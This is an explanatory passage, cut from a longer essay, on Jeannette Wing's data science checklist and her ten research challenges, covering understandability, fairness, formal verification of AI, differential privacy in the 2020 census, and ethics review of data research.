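| Understandability | Must we explain the results, show causes or let others reproduce them? | Can the insurer tell the nurse why his premium went up? |
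| Clear objectives | Do we know what we are trying to achieve, and for whom? | Does the insurer want healthier customers, or fewer sick ones? |
| Tolerance of failure | How much harm do mistakes do? | Could a wrong score leave a family without insurance? |
| Ethical, legal and societal implications | Is the project lawful and ethical, and what else will it change? | What happens to people who refuse to wear a band? |

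The dog example illustrates a serious problem. Spector recalled that about ten years earlier, some people thought Google could calculate a country's happiness from its citizens' searches, as an alternative to measuring its economic output. The score would have been so influential that Google would have had to explain how it worked, and people would then have manipulated their searches and made it worthless. Google had the data and probably a model, but gave up the idea because of what the checklist calls understandability and dependability. The insurer has the same problem, because fairness to the nurse requires it to explain the score clearly, and a clearer explanation makes the score easier to cheat.

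Even honest customers would cause problems. Norvig pointed out that when people react to a system, its makers have no data on how they will react, however many earlier records they hold. The insurer's model learned from people who did not know that walking affected their premiums. Once they know, some will walk more just for the discount, and a high step count may no longer mean what it did in the training data. Wing's life cycle ends with interpretation, so it has no obvious stage for noticing this change. Wiggins wants teams to keep monitoring a system after launch and to reduce the harms they find.

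The element on objectives fills the largest gap in the life cycle because it lets someone ask what the project is for before any data exists. Fairness comes up twice in the textbook. A team has to test whether its system works for each group, not just on average, and decide what would count as fair. Testing could reveal that the model misjudges night workers, but the insurer would still have to decide whether healthy customers should help pay for sick ones, which is a question about the purpose of insurance.

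Wing said the authors could have left ethics implicit in the other elements, such as the one on objectives, but she and Wiggins in particular wanted to address it directly. She saw a chance to tell students that "you are going to learn about ethics along with all this quantitative stuff". Norvig explained that data science had begun to affect the world, and that people in such fields have responsibilities that purely theoretical researchers can more easily avoid.

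"Data Science in Context" bases its ethics on the Belmont principles. In the 1970s, after serious abuses in publicly funded research, Congress set up a commission to work out how researchers should treat human subjects. The commission settled on respect for persons, which means letting people make their own considered choices; beneficence, which means seeking the most benefit and balancing it against the risks; and justice, which concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. Respect for persons would require the nurse's real agreement to the sale, which would be doubtful if the discount were too large for him to turn down. The insurer could defend the plan on grounds of beneficence by arguing that some customers will exercise more. Justice is a reason against the plan if the savings go mainly to healthy people with regular hours.

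The principles can conflict, and Spector gave the example of vaccinating young children against Covid-19. A young child cannot give informed consent and may benefit only slightly, but the vaccination might save a grandparent's life. Spector said that arguing through such conflicts openly leads to better and more transparent decisions. It probably does make them more transparent, but it is harder to say whether it makes them better, and he offered no evidence that it does.

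Enforcement also differs. The US government has made the Belmont principles a condition of some research funding, so a scientist who ignores them may lose a grant. An insurer that doesn't depend on such grants faces no comparable risk. Like Mittelstadt, Wiggins thinks principles are not enough unless organizations build them into the way they work. Norvig would add a body of worked cases, like the case law that supplements statutes. People who agree that privacy matters still have to decide case by case which uses of a surveillance camera are acceptable.

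Michael Tingley, an engineering manager at Meta and one of the interviewers, asked how anyone could foresee the ethical consequences of an investigation before knowing where it would lead. Wing replied that she hoped people would use the checklist at many stages, because some questions can only be answered once a model exists. She added that anticipating everything is even harder in data science than in ordinary software. This is more cautious than her earlier insistence on dealing with such questions while inventing a technology. Waiting for a working model also creates a practical problem, because by then the insurer will have paid for the data and promised savings to its managers. The checklist would give an uneasy employee good questions to ask at that point, but the managers would still decide whether to cancel the project.

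## Trust, privacy and ethics among the "Ten Research Challenge Areas"

A team can use the textbook's checklist to ask whether its system will cope with abuse or protect people's privacy, but may have no reliable way to find out. Wing had already described many of these gaps in *Ten Research Challenge Areas in Data Science*, posted on the institute's website in January 2020 and published later that year in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. She wanted to start a discussion about a broad research agenda for the field.

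Wing first asks whether data science is a discipline at all. Astrophysicists have a deep question of their own, the origin of the universe, and computer scientists ask what is computable. Wing doesn't know whether data scientists have such a question or only inherit those of computer science and statistics. She leaves this open and turns to an easier question, which is what data scientists should work on. Her ten areas are in no order of priority, and she says they are not necessarily the top ten:

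1. Scientific understanding of learning: why deep learning works, and when it fails
2. Causal reasoning: finding causes, not just correlations, in large datasets
3. Precious data: data that is expensive, records rare events or serves one small task
4. Multiple, heterogeneous data sources: combining different kinds of data in one model
5. Noisy or incomplete data: drawing sound conclusions from it
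6. Trustworthy AI
7. Computing systems for data-intensive applications: designing computers around data and counting the energy they use
8. Automating the early stages of the data life cycle, such as cleaning
9. Privacy
10. Ethics

*Challenges and Opportunities in Statistics and Data Science* (2020), by the statisticians He and Lin, presented another list in the same issue of the journal. Both lists cover causal reasoning, fairness, privacy and the combination of data sources. He and Lin include reproducibility as a separate item, while Wing includes computing systems. When the statistician Nancy Reid showed the lists side by side in a lecture, *Three Rs* (2020), she put a long arrow labeled "ethics" underneath both. The arrow fits Wing's view better than a separate tenth item does, because she sees ethical concerns arising throughout the data life cycle.

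### Real problems and human judgment

The journal also published replies. In *Stability Expanded, in Reality*, the statistician Bin Yu (2020) objected that both lists were mostly detached from real problems. She preferred challenges such as controlling Covid-19 while keeping the economy healthy, or designing genomic therapies for Alzheimer's disease, and would judge methods by how much they help with such problems.

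This criticism fits Wing's headings better than the text below them. Wing argues that data science is about using methods in a particular domain, and her examples include cancer treatment and Chinese court judgments. Organizing research by method can also make sense, since hospitals and census takers may need the same privacy technique. Green's complaint about vague goals applies to Yu's list too, because people who all want a healthy economy disagree about what one is.

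Yu's second, stronger objection is that neither list recognizes how many human judgment calls go into an analysis. Her example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which politicians cited to support austerity after the financial crisis. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin later restored data the paper had left out and corrected a coding error. The estimate of average annual growth in countries with public debt above 90% of national output rose from −0.1% to 2.2%.

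Yu's remedy is to repeat an analysis with other reasonable choices and see whether the conclusion still holds. The nurse's average step count would fail this test because it depends so heavily on how an engineer handles the gaps in the record.

For the same reason, Yu doubts that software should take over data cleaning, as Wing's area 8 might suggest. She accepts some automation but wants people to monitor it and decide the ambiguous cases it flags. Wing partly addresses this concern by asking for automation that preserves the accuracy and robustness of the final model. One of her examples, the labeling tool Snorkel, also depends on people to write its labeling rules. But software can flag only what it was designed to treat as ambiguous, and a zero in a step count looks like a valid number. He and Lin published a rejoinder to the replies, which, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of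 Public Health, discussed integrating data science with domain knowledge.

### Trustworthy AI

Wing defines trustworthy AI as AI whose decisions people can trust to be correct, reliable, robust, safe, secure and fair, especially when someone is attacking the system. She describes two ways to build this trust: explaining a model's results and proving that the model has a certain property.

The first has a weakness because a convincing explanation can lead people to trust a wrong answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Wing writes that users can better trust a model they can interpret, but their trust needs to depend on whether the model is right.

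Wing also notes that the properties can conflict, as privacy can with accuracy and robustness with efficiency. She distinguishes between audiences such as the model's developer, its user and its customer. For software that checks photographs of moles for cancer, these might be an engineer, a dermatologist and a hospital. The patient is not in any of these groups, but Wing adds that the public must ultimately trust such systems.

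The second approach relies on formal methods, which can prove that a property holds for every input, whereas a test checks one input at a time. Wing expanded on this approach in *Trustworthy AI* (2021), an article in *Communications of the ACM*. For ordinary software, engineers try to prove that a program M satisfies a property P, such as "never freezes", which is written M ⊨ P. Microsoft used such methods to find bugs in device drivers, which at the time caused a significant fraction of Windows crashes.

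For machine learning, Wing rewrites the task as D, M ⊨ P. M is now the trained model, and P might be fairness or robustness, often expressed in probabilities. The symbol ⊨ also stands for the logic and tools the engineers use to establish the result. D describes the data, including data the model has not yet seen. Wing adds it because a hiring model needs to be fair only for the people who might apply, not for every imaginable population. But someone has to describe those people in advance, and a proof based on a wrong description guarantees nothing about the real applicants. Wing acknowledges the difficulty and suggests checking D with separate statistical methods, or starting with a description simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it.

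Interval analysis is one technique for proving properties of a neural network. Suppose engineers want to show that no slight change in a photograph's brightness will make the software call a harmless mole malignant. They let the brightness of one pixel range from 0.49 to 0.51 and that of another from 0.29 to 0.31. If a neuron computes three times the first minus twice the second, its output must lie between 0.85 and 0.95. The engineers pass such ranges through the whole network. If the lowest possible score for "harmless" is still above the highest possible score for "malignant", they have proved that the software will call the mole harmless in all of the infinitely many versions of the photograph within those ranges.

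The method treats quantities that rise and fall together as if they were independent, so the ranges become wider than they should be, and after many layers they may be too wide to prove anything. The choice of P also matters, because if P is only robustness, a model that classifies every mole as harmless satisfies it perfectly.

Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual contest, which in 2025 had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Large language models are far harder to verify. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the main proof techniques still work only on small networks and that most defenses for language models have no provable guarantees, but it predicts that proofs of individual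 properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes another approach, relating language models to simpler computational models that theorists already understand.

Wing has kept to this approach. Her 2024 keynote, *Trustworthy AI*, cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In that paper, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call for a mathematical model of the world around an AI system, a safety specification and a proof that the system meets it. Such a model is even harder to get right than a description of job applicants.

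### Privacy

Wing's example for area 9 is a group of hospitals that want to predict who has a disease. They could build a better model by pooling their patients' records, but she says the US health privacy law, HIPAA, forbids it. This is slightly too strong, since hospitals may share records with patients' permission or after removing identifying details. But asking every patient is slow, and the model may need the removed details.

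She names four techniques that could help. The first, secure multi-party computation, lets the hospitals calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose three hospitals have 12, 30 and 18 patients with the disease and want only the total. The first hospital splits its 12 into three random-looking numbers that add up to 12, such as 45, −70 and 37. It keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The other two hospitals do the same with their counts. Each hospital then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 60, and no hospital has revealed its count. Real systems choose the numbers so that no single one reveals anything about a count. Training a model this way relies on the same idea but takes much more calculation.

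Homomorphic encryption would let an outside company compute on the hospitals' records without decrypting them. A zero-knowledge proof lets a hospital prove a statement about its records, for example that it followed an agreed procedure, without revealing them. Wing wrote that industry and government were using these methods as "part of a point solution to a point problem", so each addressed one narrow problem.

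None of these three techniques protects patients from what the result itself reveals. If the hospitals announce 60 cases on Monday and 61 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that a certain woman was Tuesday's only new patient has learned her diagnosis. Wing's fourth technique, differential privacy, addresses this by adding random noise to the result. Let K be the procedure that produces the published result, and let x and x′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record. K is differentially private, with privacy parameter ε, if for every set S of possible results

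Pr[K(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(x′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with one version of the woman's record as with the other. Suppose a neighbor knows every other record and thinks there is a 50% chance that she has the disease. After seeing the published result, he can be at most 62% sure.

For a count, an agency can add noise from the Laplace distribution, whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). One person changes a count by at most 1, and moving the curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Setting b = 1/ε therefore satisfies ε-differential privacy. At ε = 0.5, b is 2 and the standard deviation of the noise is 2√2, or about 2.8 people. That is a negligible 0.003% of a county with 100,000 residents, but 14% of a city block with 20, which could make the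 block's figure useless.

The agency also has to limit how much it publishes, because the privacy losses add up. If ten counts include the same person and each has ε = 0.5, their combined ε is 5, and the factor rises from 1.65 to about 148.

Wing raised the problem of small areas under area 5, using the 2020 US census as her example. The Census Bureau planned to add noise to protect privacy, and she asked how social scientists could draw conclusions from the results and combine them with decades of earlier work. The bureau used a discrete version of the normal distribution instead of the Laplace distribution, which gave a slightly weaker kind of guarantee. It then adjusted the noisy counts to remove negative numbers and make the tables consistent, but published state populations without noise. For the data that states use to draw voting districts, it set a total ε of 19.61, which guarantees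 very little privacy in the worst case, although each table used only part of that total.

Before the final release, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues tested a trial version on earlier census data. *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021) reports that the trial version tended to undercount people in racially and politically mixed precincts. The bureau chose a higher ε, and so less noise, for the final data.

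Several of the same researchers were less critical in *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024). They found the new system about as accurate as the one it replaced, in which the bureau swapped some households' records between areas. The errors were generally no larger than those from other causes, such as people being missed in the count, but could be substantial in places with few residents. So Wing was right to worry about small areas, but the older data she wanted to compare with the new also contained deliberate errors. The bureau kept the details of the swapping secret but has published how it generated the new noise, so statisticians can allow for it.

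### Ethics

Wing divides area 10 along three axes, which she takes from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo. The ethics of data concerns how people generate, record and share it. The ethics of algorithms concerns how AI systems and robots interpret it. The ethics of practices concerns responsible innovation and professional codes. For the hospitals, the first axis would cover whether patients agreed to the use of their records, the second whether the model misses more cases in one group than in another, and the third who has to check the model once doctors rely on it.

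Wing's questions for researchers include how to "detect and eliminate" racial, gender and other biases in models. Detecting these biases is a technical task, at least once someone has chosen a measure, but it may be impossible to eliminate them all, since Chouldechova proved that removing one kind of unfairness can make another unavoidable.

Under practices, Wing also proposes that institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects at American universities, have criteria and procedures specific to data. The boards apply the Belmont principles, but US rules exempt much research on public or anonymized records from full review, on the assumption that it poses little risk. The insurer that identified its customers by where they sleep shows why anonymized records can still be risky.

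Research using company data can also fall outside university ethics review. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) described how Facebook had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, without asking them, to see whether this changed the emotions in their own posts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its review program did not cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Better criteria might have led Cornell to examine the study, but they would not have given its board authority over Facebook.

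Wing does not list the criteria she wants. The need for them is growing, at least in medicine. *Considerations for ethics review of big data health research* (2018) found 131 times as many articles on big data in biomedicine from 2012 to 2017 as from 2001 to 2005. In her lecture *Trustworthy AI* (2025), Wing applied the Belmont principles directly to AI. She connected respect for persons with telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, and justice with the fairness of risk scores in court.

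In *The Future of Data Science*, another of the published replies, the biostatisticians Sach Mukherjee and Sylvia Richardson (2020) pointed out that an algorithm can be reliable and easy to interpret but still "profoundly unethical". An example would be a model that accurately identifies sick people so that an insurer can refuse to cover them. Mukherjee and Richardson concluded that society and politics have to decide what is fair, and that data scientists cannot do it for them.

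This disagreement is partly about what "trustworthy" means. Wing counts fairness as part of trustworthiness, so she would not call an unfair algorithm trustworthy. A condensed version of *Ten Research Challenge Areas in Data Science* adds "ethical" to the list of properties. But adding properties to the definition doesn't settle who decides whether an algorithm has them. In her 2021 article, Wing came closer to the opposing view when she wrote that it may be impossible to formalize ethics, and that law, policy and social norms could provide the context for the questions engineers can formalize.

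Data scientists still have to deal with fairness even if it is left to politics. Legislators often write only that a system must not discriminate, so an engineer has to choose the fairness measure and the cutoff. Mukherjee and Richardson want researchers to find ways to build ethical constraints into learning algorithms and to develop tools that let many kinds of people question a system and debate what it does. They acknowledge that such tools will be hard to make for complex models, which may have no simplified version that people can understand.
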